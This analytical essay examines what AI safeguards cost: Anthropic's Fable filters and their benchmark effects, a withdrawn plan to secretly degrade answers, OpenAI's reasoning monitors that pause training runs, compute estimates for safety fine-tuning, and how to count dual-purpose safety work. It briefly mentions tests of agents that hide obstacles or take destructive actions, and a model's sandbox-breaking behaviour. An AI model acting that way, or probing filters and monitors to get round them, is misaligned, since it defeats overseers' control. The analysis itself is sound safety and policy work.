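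*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says several outside organisations reported that they, too, could not fully evaluate Fable 5, because the product refused some prompts and sent others to Opus. The testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5 with this fallback switched on. *Behold Mythos!*, from the same publisher, reports that Fable 5 scored four points higher than the next-best model, Opus 4.8, which was also the fallback model. On the diverted questions, the firm was in effect comparing Opus with Opus, so Fable's own lead was probably a little larger.

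### The Terminal-Bench gap

The card for version 5.1 gives scores for both products on one test, Terminal-Bench 4.0. The test has 66 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, in areas such as computational biology, physics simulation, formal proofs and GPU performance.

| | Score | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 60.9% | 660 |
| Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | 990 |
| Opus 5 | 52.3% | 990 |
| Fable 5 | 42.0% | 990 |

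Mythos 5.1 is ahead of Fable 5.1 by 5.1 points, or about 8 per cent of its score. A footnote on the launch page, which paddo quotes, attributes the gap to tasks on which "our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". The word "earlier" suggests that Anthropic tested Fable before finishing the filters it released. If so, customers may have lost less than 5.1 points.

paddo calls the gap real because the standard error is about two points per model. That isn't quite enough by itself. Anthropic gives errors of 1.6 to 2 points, which is what one gets by treating every trial as independent. On that basis, the gap is 5.1 ± 4.8 points, so it only just excludes zero. But that calculation is too pessimistic, because it is unpaired and both products faced the same 66 tasks. The filters very likely did cost Fable something here, though the size is uncertain.

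Diverting a trial can turn at most one success into a failure, so the gap, taken at face value, also means that the filters made at least 50 of Fable's 990 trials fail. That is equivalent to three or four tasks failing every time. The filters probably diverted more trials than that, since Opus will have solved some of the tasks it received and Mythos would have failed others.

None of the listed subjects is cybersecurity. paddo concludes that the cyber filter was wrongly triggered by GPU code and proof software. This is plausible, but the card's description of the test doesn't identify the tasks.

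For version 5, the card gives 45 per cent for Mythos and 42 for Fable. The gaps differ by two points, which is too little to show a trend. Such a gap could still widen over time, because both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 sent cyber requests to Opus 4.8, and diverting requests lowers performance more when the main model improves and the fallback doesn't.

Version 5.2 seems to have no matching pair of scores. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test on 1,829 known software vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 per cent of them, and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, rediscovered 81.3 per cent. Those are different models, so the 8-point difference does not measure how much Fable's filters lower scores.

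### How often the filters step in

At launch, Anthropic said the filter intervened in under 5 per cent of Fable 5 sessions, and that in the rest the model performed effectively the same as Mythos 5. This is expected, because the two models have identical weights and differ only when the filter intervenes. The reported rate is an average, and individual rates varied widely. For example, a biologist might have met the filter in nearly every session and a novelist in none.

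The rate depends heavily on the work and on what one counts. All of these figures except the first come from the version 5.1 card, and paddo quotes the last three from it. Gray Swan is a company that tests AI security. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that an agent reads.

| | Share that went to a fallback model |
|---|---|
| Fable 5, customers' sessions | under 5% |
| Fable 5.1, multi-agent ProgramBench, episodes with at least one diverted turn | 72% |
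| The same runs, all turns | under 1% |
| Fable 5.1, Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark, all runs | 23% |
| The same benchmark, coding runs only | about half |
| Fable 5.1, requests from Gray Swan's coding attacker | 95% |

A test in which filters divert 95 per cent of the requests measures very little of Fable's own performance. In that case, though, the requests were meant to look like attacks, so the filters were working as intended.

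The ProgramBench figures are more surprising. The benchmark asks an agent to rebuild a program from its compiled file and documentation, and Fable's filters still treat work on compiled files as sensitive. The earlier Fable 5 did worse, with a fallback rate that *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* puts at 100 per cent. A rate of 72 per cent of episodes is nevertheless compatible with under 1 per cent of turns, because the episodes are long. If the filters divert each turn with probability q, the chance that they divert at least one turn in n is

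1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q at 0.5 per cent, a ten-turn chat has a 4.9 per cent chance of a diversion, and a 254-turn job has a 72 per cent chance. These figures are rough because real diversions cluster by subject, but they suggest that "under 5 per cent of sessions" would be a poor forecast for anyone who runs agents for hours. Anthropic therefore advises reading these ProgramBench scores as a comparison between ways of organising agents, not as absolute measures.

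Anthropic has since made the filters less intrusive. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports 85 per cent fewer interventions on medical or biology questions with version 5.1, and roughly 60 per cent fewer per session on cybersecurity for some users. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that the interventions were one reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude. Leike expected a performance tax to drive customers away in this way, but here the filters were responsible.

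With version 5.2, blocks fell by about another 55 per cent, according to Help Net Security, with drops of 60 per cent for cybersecurity and 40 per cent for biology. Biology requests now go to Opus 5, a stronger fallback than Opus 4.8. Fable 5.2's loss on Terminal-Bench would be about 2 points, 60 per cent less than the 5.1-point gap, only if blocks on those tasks also fell by 60 per cent and Fable's lead over its fallback stayed the same.

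### A safeguard that users would not have seen

Testers can count diversions when they are notified of them, but one of Fable 5's original safeguards gave no notice. The first version of Fable 5's system card, dated 9 June 2026, described measures against people using the model to develop their own frontier language models. Fable would still answer these users, but its answers would be worse.

Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the passage in his review of the card, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic planned to alter the user's prompt, use steering vectors (fixed adjustments to the model's internal activity while it runs) or apply parameter-efficient fine-tuning (the family of methods that includes LoRA). It estimated these measures would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

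Understanding AI reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling", and that Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, found it "shockingly hostile". Critics feared that it would prevent academics from benchmarking the model or doing research in the public interest. Late the next evening, Anthropic yielded to the criticism and announced that these requests, too, would visibly go to Opus 4.8. It revised the card on 11 June.

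In the statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic explains the secrecy by saying that a hidden safeguard can be narrow, whereas people can probe a visible one, so it has to be broader and catches more harmless requests. Anthropic called the secrecy the wrong trade-off and apologised. Mowshowitz accepts the logic but thinks the plan was indefensible, because many more people would worry about secret interference than would experience it.

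The critics were clearly right about measuring capability, because a tester who sees only a low score can't distinguish hidden degradation from a weaker model. The 0.03 per cent estimate would not have reassured someone testing a model on AI research tasks, since the safeguard might have affected most of the questions.

Switching on a LoRA adapter for a single flagged request blurs the line between training and filtering, because it changes the model's effective weights for that request only. It makes sense to count the adapter as an external safeguard, since everyone else gets the unaltered model. But anyone who triggers it during an evaluation would be testing a differently trained model without knowing it.

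### What filters and monitors cost to run

External safeguards also use compute each time they check something, and the amount depends mostly on the size of the checking model and how much it reads. As a rough example, a classifier a tenth the size of the main model that reads every token adds about 10 per cent to the compute. If a first check that uses very little compute passes only one conversation in twenty to that classifier, the addition falls to about half a per cent plus the compute for the first check.

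Understanding AI, drawing on two papers about how Anthropic's filters work, writes that the system Anthropic introduced earlier in 2026 catches harmful prompts more reliably and dramatically reduces the cost of filtering. A percentage for such a system needs a clear baseline. "40 per cent cheaper" might be relative to an old filter, while "4 per cent overhead" would be relative to the model the filter protects. Diverting a request from Fable to Opus 4.8 may even save compute, because Fable is larger and more expensive.

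OpenAI has published a compute figure for a different kind of safeguard, monitoring its own models for misbehaviour. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes the system, which OpenAI announced in August 2026. It covers all training and evaluation in which models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above can use tools, and all inference with Astra, then unreleased. Automated monitors read a model's reasoning and examine its internal state, and an automated investigator follows up anything suspicious. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes, and a run stops if they can't clear the warning in that time.

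OpenAI put the compute used for monitoring at "roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored". This is not a share of OpenAI's total compute, its research compute, or the compute of a safety training run. Inference means running a model to produce output. In reinforcement learning, that includes generating answers but not updating the weights. If generation took 60 per cent of a run's compute, monitoring all of it would add 12 per cent to the run. If the monitored inference made up a tenth of OpenAI's total compute, monitoring would add 2 per cent to that total. OpenAI did not disclose what share of its compute it monitors, so outsiders cannot calculate the actual addition to the total.

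A spokesperson told The Register that the cost of this monitoring reflects internal research and that OpenAI will not pass it on to customers. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks while it secured its research systems, and kept its largest planned run on hold. The 20 per cent doesn't include the time lost to these delays.

Some costs of external safeguards don't appear in benchmark scores or compute. Anthropic requires all traffic to its Mythos-class models to be retained for 30 days, which helps it find attacks spread over many requests and reduce false alarms. A business with strict privacy rules may find this a bigger obstacle than any filter. Outside testers also spent over 1,000 hours looking for weaknesses in Fable 5's filters before launch. This testing and the training of the classifiers belong in a company's safety budget, but neither is part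 of fine-tuning the main model.

### What the comparison isolates

The gap between Fable and Mythos measures the effect of Fable's stricter safeguards, apart from chance and any difference in test settings. It may understate the full effect of filtering. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) says the two have "different levels of safeguards", but the system card states in one place that Mythos 5.1 has none. If the tested Mythos kept some filters, a model with no filters might have scored higher.

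The subtraction also cancels the safety training that the two products share. The card contains direct evidence that Mythos has had such training. According to a passage quoted by paddo, Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks measured slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused.

If Anthropic had also tested a matched helpful-only version on Terminal-Bench, that version might have scored 61 per cent or 70 per cent. Safety fine-tuning would have barely lowered the score on these tasks in the first case, and would have lowered it by 9 points in the second. Fable would be 5.1 points behind Mythos either way.

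A developer can also move capability costs between training and filters. It could train a model to refuse less and rely on stricter filters, which might lower the capability cost of its safety fine-tuning while the system customers use scores the same as before. Anyone comparing companies only on the cost of fine-tuning would count that as an improvement, even if no customer were better off.

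## Counting the compute of a safety training run

Safety fine-tuning usually takes little compute compared with pretraining. Anyone can estimate the compute of a single run from the size of the model, the number of tokens and the type of chip. It is harder to decide which runs to include, and how much of a run's compute to attribute to safety when the run also trained the model for other purposes.

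### From tokens to FLOP

When a model reads or writes a token, each of its weights takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. A forward pass through N weights for T tokens therefore takes about 2NT FLOP. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each weight and takes about twice as much. Together they give the standard estimate:

supervised training ≈ 6 × N × T

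The token count T includes repeats, so five passes through 1,000 examples of 500 tokens make 2.5 million tokens. For models that send each token through only part of the network, N is the number of weights used per token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion per token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

Reinforcement learning takes more compute because the model has to write its own training data. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts 2NT for writing the answers and 6NT for updating the weights on them. Many methods also run the answers through a frozen copy of the model to keep training from drifting too far from it, which adds another 2NT. (Researchers also call this copy a reference model, but it is used to limit drift, not to measure a capability cost.) The total is 10NT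 with the frozen copy and 8NT without it.

*A Model Can Help Itself* (2025) also arrives at 10NT, but its version of the GRPO algorithm recalculates how probable each answer was under the version of the model that wrote it, instead of using a frozen copy. A run that also uses a frozen copy takes 12NT. A reward model with M weights adds 2MT for reading the answers. M can be large, since DeepSeek gave R1's helpfulness reward model the same architecture as R1.

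Suppose a developer has 1,000 safety prompts for a model with 32 billion weights, and each answer, with its prompt, is 1,000 tokens long. One supervised pass takes 6 × 32 billion × 1 million, or 1.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. For reinforcement learning, suppose the model generates 16 answers to each prompt, as DeepSeek's did, and the developer also uses a frozen copy of the model and a reward model of the same size. The multiplier rises from 6 to 12 and the token count from 1 million to 16 million, so one pass takes 6.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, 32 times as much.

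Most of that difference comes from the extra answers, which seems typical. *A Model Can Help Itself* compares GRPO with a simpler method that needs no reward and uses 8NT of compute. GRPO's multiplier is only a quarter higher, but on one 7-billion-weight model it used nine times as much compute per round because it processed about seven times as many tokens.

### From FLOP to GPU-hours

The conversion uses the chip's peak speed and its utilisation:

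GPU-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600)

DeepSeek-V3 is a good check on both formulas. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, so the 6NT rule gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Pretraining used 2.664 million H800 chip-hours. Each chip's peak for 16-bit arithmetic is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the chips averaged about 35 per cent of that peak. Putting all 671 billion weights into the 6NT rule would give several times more arithmetic than the chips could have done.

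Utilisation is hard to estimate reliably. Ettinger and colleagues report 41 per cent for Olmo 3's 32-billion-weight model during pretraining, but the 6NT estimate and the hours the main pretraining run occupied imply only about 30 per cent. Those hours include crashes and restarts, and the 6NT rule leaves out some arithmetic that grows with the length of the text.

Utilisation is usually lower in post-training, as Olmo 3's idle chips showed. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on another open model, puts it well below 10 per cent. The model's post-training took 4,000 of about 250,000 GPU-hours, or 1.6 per cent, but only 0.6 per cent of the FLOP. Both percentages are correct, so a company could make its safety training look larger or smaller by choosing which one to report.

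Estimates for closed models have to assume a utilisation. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 5 to 20 per cent for reinforcement learning in its main text but 1 to 10 per cent in its appendix. Halving the assumed utilisation doubles the estimated GPU time. On chips as fast as the H800, the 1,000-prompt example above would take about 8 GPU-minutes for supervised training at 40 per cent utilisation and 17 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning at 10 per cent. Reinforcement learning would then take 128 times as much GPU time, compared with 32 times at equal utilisation.

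### A safety run that cost a few dollars

Huang and colleagues timed the training behind their "Safety Tax" results, so their paper gives the whole compute of a run that did nothing but safety fine-tuning. They trained all the weights of s1.1-32B on eight H200 chips. DirectRefusal took 0.167 hours and SafeChain 0.245:

8 × 0.167 = 1.3 GPU-hours

8 × 0.245 = 2.0 GPU-hours

The runs would cost between $2 and $6 each at the $1.50 to $3 an hour that Denain and Wu assume for an H800. The cheaper run damaged the model's reasoning far more, so a safety run's compute is a poor guide to how much capability the model loses.

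Huang and colleagues attribute SafeChain's longer training time to its longer reasoning, but the difference in length is much greater than the difference in time. If a DirectRefusal example has 100 tokens and a SafeChain example has 1,000, SafeChain would need ten times the FLOP, yet it took only 1.47 times as long. On those assumptions, DirectRefusal used about 2 per cent of the chips' peak speed and SafeChain about 14 per cent. Most of the training time was probably spent on work that doesn't depend on example length, such as updating 32 billion weights at every step.

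Other experiments on small models use similar amounts of compute. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) reports about 1.5 hours on four GPUs, or 6 GPU-hours, to fine-tune a model with 4 billion weights on 9,000 examples, three times over. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), one pass of direct preference optimisation took about 1.5 hours on one GPU. The paper also compares training methods at a fixed budget of half a GPU-hour each. This is a fair way to rank methods that need different amounts of compute, but few of the capability studies do it.

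### Published post-training runs

Developers of larger models generally report compute for post-training as a whole. The shares below are fractions of all training compute, including pretraining. The GPU-hours are for different chips, so the shares are easier to compare than the GPU-hours.

| | Post-training | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | 65 petaflop/s-days | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 5,000 GPU-hours | 0.2% |
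| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 147,000 GPU-hours | 5% |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B (2025) | up to 221,000 GPU-hours | up to 16% |
| EngGPT2 (2026) | 4,000 GPU-hours | 1.6% |

The InstructGPT figure adds the compute that Ouyang and colleagues report for supervised training and for reinforcement learning. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) correctly puts the supervised part at about 0.1 per cent of pretraining compute, but it puts the reward model and reinforcement learning together at 0.2 per cent. OpenAI's figure for the reinforcement learning alone is 1.6 per cent. Applying the 6NT rule to the 256,000 answers in that stage gives almost exactly the lower estimate. The gap is probably due to the pretraining text that OpenAI mixed in to protect benchmark scores, which the model also had to process and which this calculation omits. If so, most of the compute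 in InstructGPT's reinforcement learning went towards limiting its capability cost.

DeepSeek-V3's 5,000 hours of post-training cost $10,000 at the $2 an hour DeepSeek assumes. The post-training used reasoning data from models in the R1 series, but the table of costs doesn't include training those models. *DeepSeek-R1* reports 41,000 hours for R1 itself, 5,000 for creating supervised training data and 101,000 for R1-Zero, an earlier model trained only by reinforcement learning. Together these cost $294,000 at the same rate. That total excludes the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3-Base, on which both models depend, so it understates the cost of building R1 from scratch by a factor of about twenty. Excluding R1-Zero lowers the share in the table from 5 per cent to 1.6 per cent.

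R1's figures also give a rough upper limit on the compute for one part of its safety training. If the second reinforcement learning stage took all 41,000 GPU-hours and each of its 1,700 steps took equally long, the last 400 steps would have used about 9,600 GPU-hours, a third of a per cent of the compute for pretraining and R1 together. Only those steps used the harmlessness reward, but they also trained helpfulness and reasoning, so safety alone accounted for less.

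Ettinger and colleagues report time instead of a single total in GPU-hours. They had a cluster of 1,024 H100 chips for 56 days and spent about 9 of those days on post-training. The table's figure is based on every chip being busy, which probably wasn't the case. For supervised training, they tried four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 chips for 36 hours, which comes to about 9,200 GPU-hours a run, or 37,000 in all. They spent another 12 hours testing, merging and confirming checkpoints. If Olmo 3's safety prompts, a little under 4 per cent of the mix, were of average length, training on them took about 350 GPU-hours in the run that the team kept and 1,400 across all four. The larger figure is about 0.1 per cent of the GPU-hours the cluster could supply in 56 days.

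None of the figures in the table separates safety training from the rest. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a legal model from Thomson Reuters, comes closer to doing so. The developers started from the open model Qwen3.5-397B and first moved its values towards a public written constitution, a step they call value re-alignment. This step took 210 GPU-hours and the later training took 87,842, so it added about 0.24 per cent in GPU-hours and 0.11 per cent in FLOP. The 210 GPU-hours include some work other than safety training, because value re-alignment covers more than refusing harmful requests. They also leave out some safety training, because the later reinforcement learning includes rewards based on the constitution.

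The denominator also needs care, because neither *Thomson* figure includes Qwen's original pretraining. The hours recorded in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* likewise omit the base model's original pretraining. The paper lists about 17,200 GPU-hours of supervised training and 763 of reinforcement learning, which together make up a third of the recorded hours. The rest covers continued pretraining and some minor steps.

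### Why post-training's share has grown

In a 2025 article, writers from Google DeepMind and the research group Epoch AI estimated that pretraining took 90 to 99 per cent of a model's training compute when officials drafted the EU's AI Act. They reported that compute for reasoning training had since grown about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, they wrote, reasoning training could soon take up most of the total.

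One reason is that reasoning training keeps improving models after the gains from extra pretraining have begun to shrink. Shen and colleagues tested this by training small chess models on human games, then by reinforcement learning on puzzles. For a model with 20 million weights, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 per cent as the total budget grew. A chess model is very different from a chatbot, but developers have acted as though the result also applies to language models. After releasing Olmo 3, the team continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips, using about 113,000 GPU-hours. That raised the upper limit on post-training's share of compute from 16 to 22 per cent.

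Outsiders can overestimate this growth. The Epoch article puts R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at a fifth of its base model's pretraining compute. DeepSeek reports 101,000 GPU-hours for the reinforcement learning and about 2.8 million for the base model, a ratio of less than 4 per cent.

Post-training can take a larger share of compute without safety training doing so. Suppose pretraining takes 100 units of compute, and post-training grows from 2 units to 20 because of work on mathematics and programming. If safety training takes half a unit both times, its share of post-training falls from 25 per cent to 2.5 per cent, and its share of the total falls slightly. A company could truthfully report a tenfold rise in post-training compute without having done any more safety training.

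The compute used for safety training may still have risen in absolute terms. A reasoning model's refusal can include hundreds of words of thought, and reinforcement learning needs many such answers for each prompt. But this would increase the compute per safety example, so a developer could use more compute in total even with fewer examples.

### What the final run leaves out

The compute of the run that produced the released weights is the easiest figure to report, but it is only part of the compute the developer used. Denain and Wu compared the compute of released models' final runs with R&D compute, which covers experiments, data generation and training but not serving customers. They took the R&D spending of two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, from stock market filings, and used an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

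| | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The MiniMax share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models' training lowers the share to 12.2 per cent, which is somewhat too low because the R&D total still includes research on them. All three figures are shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

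The ratios describe whole companies and mostly reflect work on capability, so they don't justify multiplying a final safety run by ten to estimate the total compute used to develop it. Safety training could need proportionally more experiments, because developers have to balance harmful answers against needless refusals, or fewer, if they reuse an old recipe.

Discarded runs are the most obvious omission from reported compute. In *Safety Mid-Training*, a full set of supervised runs for one model size took 10 to 15 hours, while a single run took an hour and a half. DeepSeek tested its method for R1 on a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model using A100 chips, but its cost table lists only H800 hours and so excludes those experiments.

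Reward models need compute both to train and to run. DeepSeek trained a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers marked safe or unsafe, but its cost table has no separate entry for this model. Thomson Reuters counts the models that judged its answers during reinforcement learning, which occupied 32 chips throughout and added about 15 per cent to the GPU-hours of the training itself.

Generating the training data can take longer than training on it. *Safety Mid-Training* used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to generate data, which took one to two days because of limits on how fast the researchers could send requests. This work would add to their bills but not to their GPU-hours, because it used none of their own GPUs. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* lists such bills separately from training and notes that a developer could instead run an open model locally, which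 would use the developer's own compute. Huang and colleagues' 2.0 GPU-hours for SafeChain likewise exclude the compute used by the larger DeepSeek model that wrote its answers.

Testing adds to the compute of a safety training run. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026), a study of preference tuning, evaluation took about 29 per cent of the reported compute for training and evaluation, a total that excludes jobs that crashed. For a small safety run, testing can take more compute than training. Huang and colleagues tested each version of s1.1-32B on 1,728 questions. If the answers averaged 2,000 tokens, testing one version took about 2.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, more than twice the estimate above for training on DirectRefusal.

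Human labelling uses almost no compute, so a count of FLOP or GPU-hours will not reflect it, but it can still affect the result. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues collected only one contractor's label for most comparisons, even though their labellers agreed with each other only about 73 per cent of the time. A report on safety training should state the hours or money spent on labelling alongside the compute.

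### Dividing a joint run

When one run trains a model for both safety and helpfulness, whoever reports the compute has to decide how much of it to attribute to safety. For example, if training for helpfulness alone would take 80 GPU-hours, safety alone 30, and both together 100, the joint run saves 10 GPU-hours, perhaps because both kinds of training can share the same tests and setup.

| | Safety | Helpfulness | Sum |
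|---|---|---|---|
| Added last | 100 − 80 = 20 | 100 − 30 = 70 | 90 |
| Alone | 30 | 80 | 110 |
| Shapley average | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The added-last figure is the compute the developer would save by dropping safety from the run. A company deciding whether to keep its safety data should use this figure, 20, as should a regulator asking how much compute a safety requirement adds for a company that will train for helpfulness anyway. The figure also corresponds to a capability comparison between a model and a version that lacks only the safety training.

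The stand-alone figure of 30 hours is how long safety training would take if done separately. It suits a group adding safety to a finished open model, and it is the right figure to compare with a separate run like Huang and colleagues'. A company that added up stand-alone figures for every purpose of its training would report 110 hours for a run that took 100.

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages the compute a purpose adds over all the orders in which the purposes could be added. Safety adds 30 hours if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its share is 25. The shares always add up to the actual total, which makes this rule suitable for dividing a budget between teams. It is a poor guide to whether to cancel the safety training, because cancelling would save only 20 hours.

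A joint run can take more compute than the separate runs combined. If safety training weakened the model's mathematics and the developer added general data to repair it, the joint run might take 120 hours. Safety training would then account for 40 hours when added last, still 30 when run alone, and 35 on average. The stand-alone figure leaves out the repair, which is needed only because of the safety training. All these comparisons assume that the runs reach the same standard. A joint run that takes 100 hours but leaves the model worse at mathematics has traded capability for lower compute.

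The rules also require compute figures for runs that nobody has carried out. With reasoning as a third purpose, the Shapley value requires figures for seven combinations, and the developer normally runs only one. A practical substitute is to split the run's compute in proportion to tokens, counting those in safety prompts and their answers toward safety. DeepSeek could do this for the general prompts in R1's last 400 steps, because it assigned each prompt to either a safety or a helpfulness dataset. Token shares ignore any savings from combining the work, and they leave out data that the developer added only to repair damage. But a developer can calculate them from its logs without retraining, and an auditor with the same logs can check the calculation.

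## Deciding which of a company's compute counts as safety work

A company can log every GPU-hour it uses and still not know how much of its compute went to safety, because someone has to decide what each job was for. The same problem arises on a smaller scale when dividing one joint training run between safety and helpfulness. For a company-wide total, someone also has to classify experiments, tests, monitoring and research that never leads to a released model.

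### Work with two purposes

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on slowing AI development, counts alignment, interpretability, and testing and evaluation as safety research. Work in any of these areas can be dual-purpose, meaning that it improves both safety and capability. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, and a tool that helps them detect deception may also help them find out why the model makes mistakes in algebra. Oversight researchers train models to check other models' work, and a better checker also provides a better reward for reinforcement learning on code.

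Preference tuning is the most familiar case. Raters like answers that are polite and harmless, but also correct and well organised, so training on their rankings encourages all of these qualities at once.

Evaluation is harder to classify. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tests of whether an agent takes destructive actions or hides the obstacles that kept it from finishing a task. An agent that stops deleting files by mistake is both safer and easier to sell. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI tracks signs of misalignment from step to step and uses them when deciding whether to continue or change a run. Those checks are meant for safety, but they also help guide a run that may be making the model more capable.

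### Why a better safety score doesn't settle the matter

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that many safety tests largely measure general ability. If a company counts work as safety work because it raises a model's scores on such tests, it could therefore include work that mainly improves general ability.

"Safetywashing" uses the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ability tests, including MMLU, GSM8K and HellaSwag, with each test rescaled to the same mean and spread. Its general capability score is the first principal component, the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. This captured 70.8 per cent of the variation among the models. For each safety benchmark, the paper reports how closely the models' ranking on safety matched their ranking on capability. It also compares the safety rankings with training compute for the 21 models whose compute could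 be found or estimated.

Two of the benchmarks measure how well a model's answers suit human preferences, which developers often treat as a measure of alignment. In MT-Bench, a language model grades 80 conversations, and in Chatbot Arena, people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. MT-Bench scores correlated 78.7 per cent with the capability score and 79.8 per cent with training compute. The figures for Chatbot Arena were 62.1 and 61.5 per cent.

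For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with each other, and Ren and colleagues call anything below 40 per cent low. The estimates for MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena are imprecise, and only MT-Bench's correlation with capability is clearly above 40 per cent. Even if all 26 models had scores on both benchmarks, the 95 per cent intervals would run from about 57 to 90 per cent for MT-Bench and from about 31 to 81 per cent for Chatbot Arena.

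Some of the best base models, which have had no preference tuning, beat many chat models on MT-Bench. A company could therefore train a larger model, see its MT-Bench score rise, and advertise the rise as progress on alignment. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) has since applied the word to safety cases, which are arguments that a model will not cause harm. Westover expects them to become a stamp of approval for companies that continue to act dangerously.

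Ren and colleagues also describe the older argument over whether preference tuning is safety work. Defenders of preference tuning distinguish what a model can do from how readily people can direct it. They worry that a model's abilities will carry over to unfamiliar situations when its good behaviour does not. Critics reply that people prefer smarter models, so training on their preferences improves general ability, much of it for business tasks such as summarising and completing code. Ren and colleagues consider both arguments unreliable and prefer to measure. The defenders' distinction seems logically sound to me, but a benchmark that mostly tracks capability can't show that a company has made its models easier to direct.

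The correlations compare different models with each other, not one model before and after training. InstructGPT's raters preferred its answers even though some of its benchmark scores had fallen, so preference tuning can move human preference and benchmark scores in opposite directions. The chat models also date from 2024 or earlier, before reasoning training was common. Neither benchmark tests refusal of harmful requests, so these results are no evidence that refusal training is really capability work.

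### Three rules for dual-purpose work

Suppose a company uses 68 units of R&D compute: 54 on work that only improves capability, 4 on work that only improves safety, and 10 on work that does both. Its safety share depends on the rule for counting those 10 units.

| Rule for dual-purpose work | Safety units | Share of R&D compute |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as capability | 4 | 5.9% |
| Split it equally | 9 | 13.2% |
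| Count it as safety | 14 | 20.6% |

Counting dual-purpose work as capability work makes the safety figure hard to inflate, but it leaves out some valuable safety research. If a regulator also capped capability compute, interpretability research that helped the product would count against the cap just as pretraining does, and companies would have a reason to drop it.

Counting it as safety removes that penalty but encourages relabelling. Almost any improvement to a chat model makes it better at doing what people intend, so a company could report much of its ordinary product work as safety work without changing what it does.

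The option that sounds fairest, splitting each project's compute between safety and capability, requires a weight for every project. Even dividing a single training run requires figures from runs that nobody has carried out, and no experiment could supply the weight for research that might pay off in three years. A fixed half-and-half rule avoids these estimates, but a company could then add a small safety component to a large capability project and count half of the project's compute as safety work.

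The right rule depends on how the figure will be used. A limit meant to slow AI progress should count dual-purpose work as capability work, because exempting it would leave a large loophole. When the figure is used to judge how much effort a company puts into safety, the same rule gives only a minimum. A company could report dual-purpose work separately so that readers can apply either rule.

### Two definitions of capability work

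Two proposals from 17 November 2026 are attempts to separate safety compute from capability compute across a whole company. Both are meant for pacing, which means deliberately slowing progress at the frontier, and both are heavily weighted towards counting work as capability when its category is unclear.

In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition with three properties. Cutting the compute for "capabilities activities" should substantially slow AI progress. This should hold even when companies adjust or rename their work to escape the label. And reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how useful it is.

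They point out that a very simple definition, counting everything an AI company does as capability work, would satisfy all of this. They still exempt some activities, so that companies can spend the remaining compute on safety and because outside access to models spreads power and information about what the models can do. The exempt categories include "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development".

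In borderline cases, Westover and Sheffield would much rather classify harmless work as capability work than misclassify capability work as something else. They treat activities that need little computation as negligible, whatever their classification. If the definition proves too hard to apply, they suggest dropping one or both of the narrow exemptions. That would do little harm to a scheme for slowing AI, but without the safety exemption there would no longer be a separate figure for safety.

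*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) begins with a log of everything that runs on a company's chips. The log has four types of workload: R&D, external inference (serving customers), internal inference (the company's own use of its models) and monitoring. An R&D entry records the job's owner, the chips and hours it used, its code and data, and any jobs or agents it started. An inference entry records the model, the number of tokens, and whether the output later feeds into training.

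The company then converts the hours on different chips to a common unit and sorts the jobs using both AI and human judgement. Dean and Larsen define capability compute as compute with any positive effect on capabilities, including compute used for work that also improves safety. The main examples are experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and internal inference that supports any of these.

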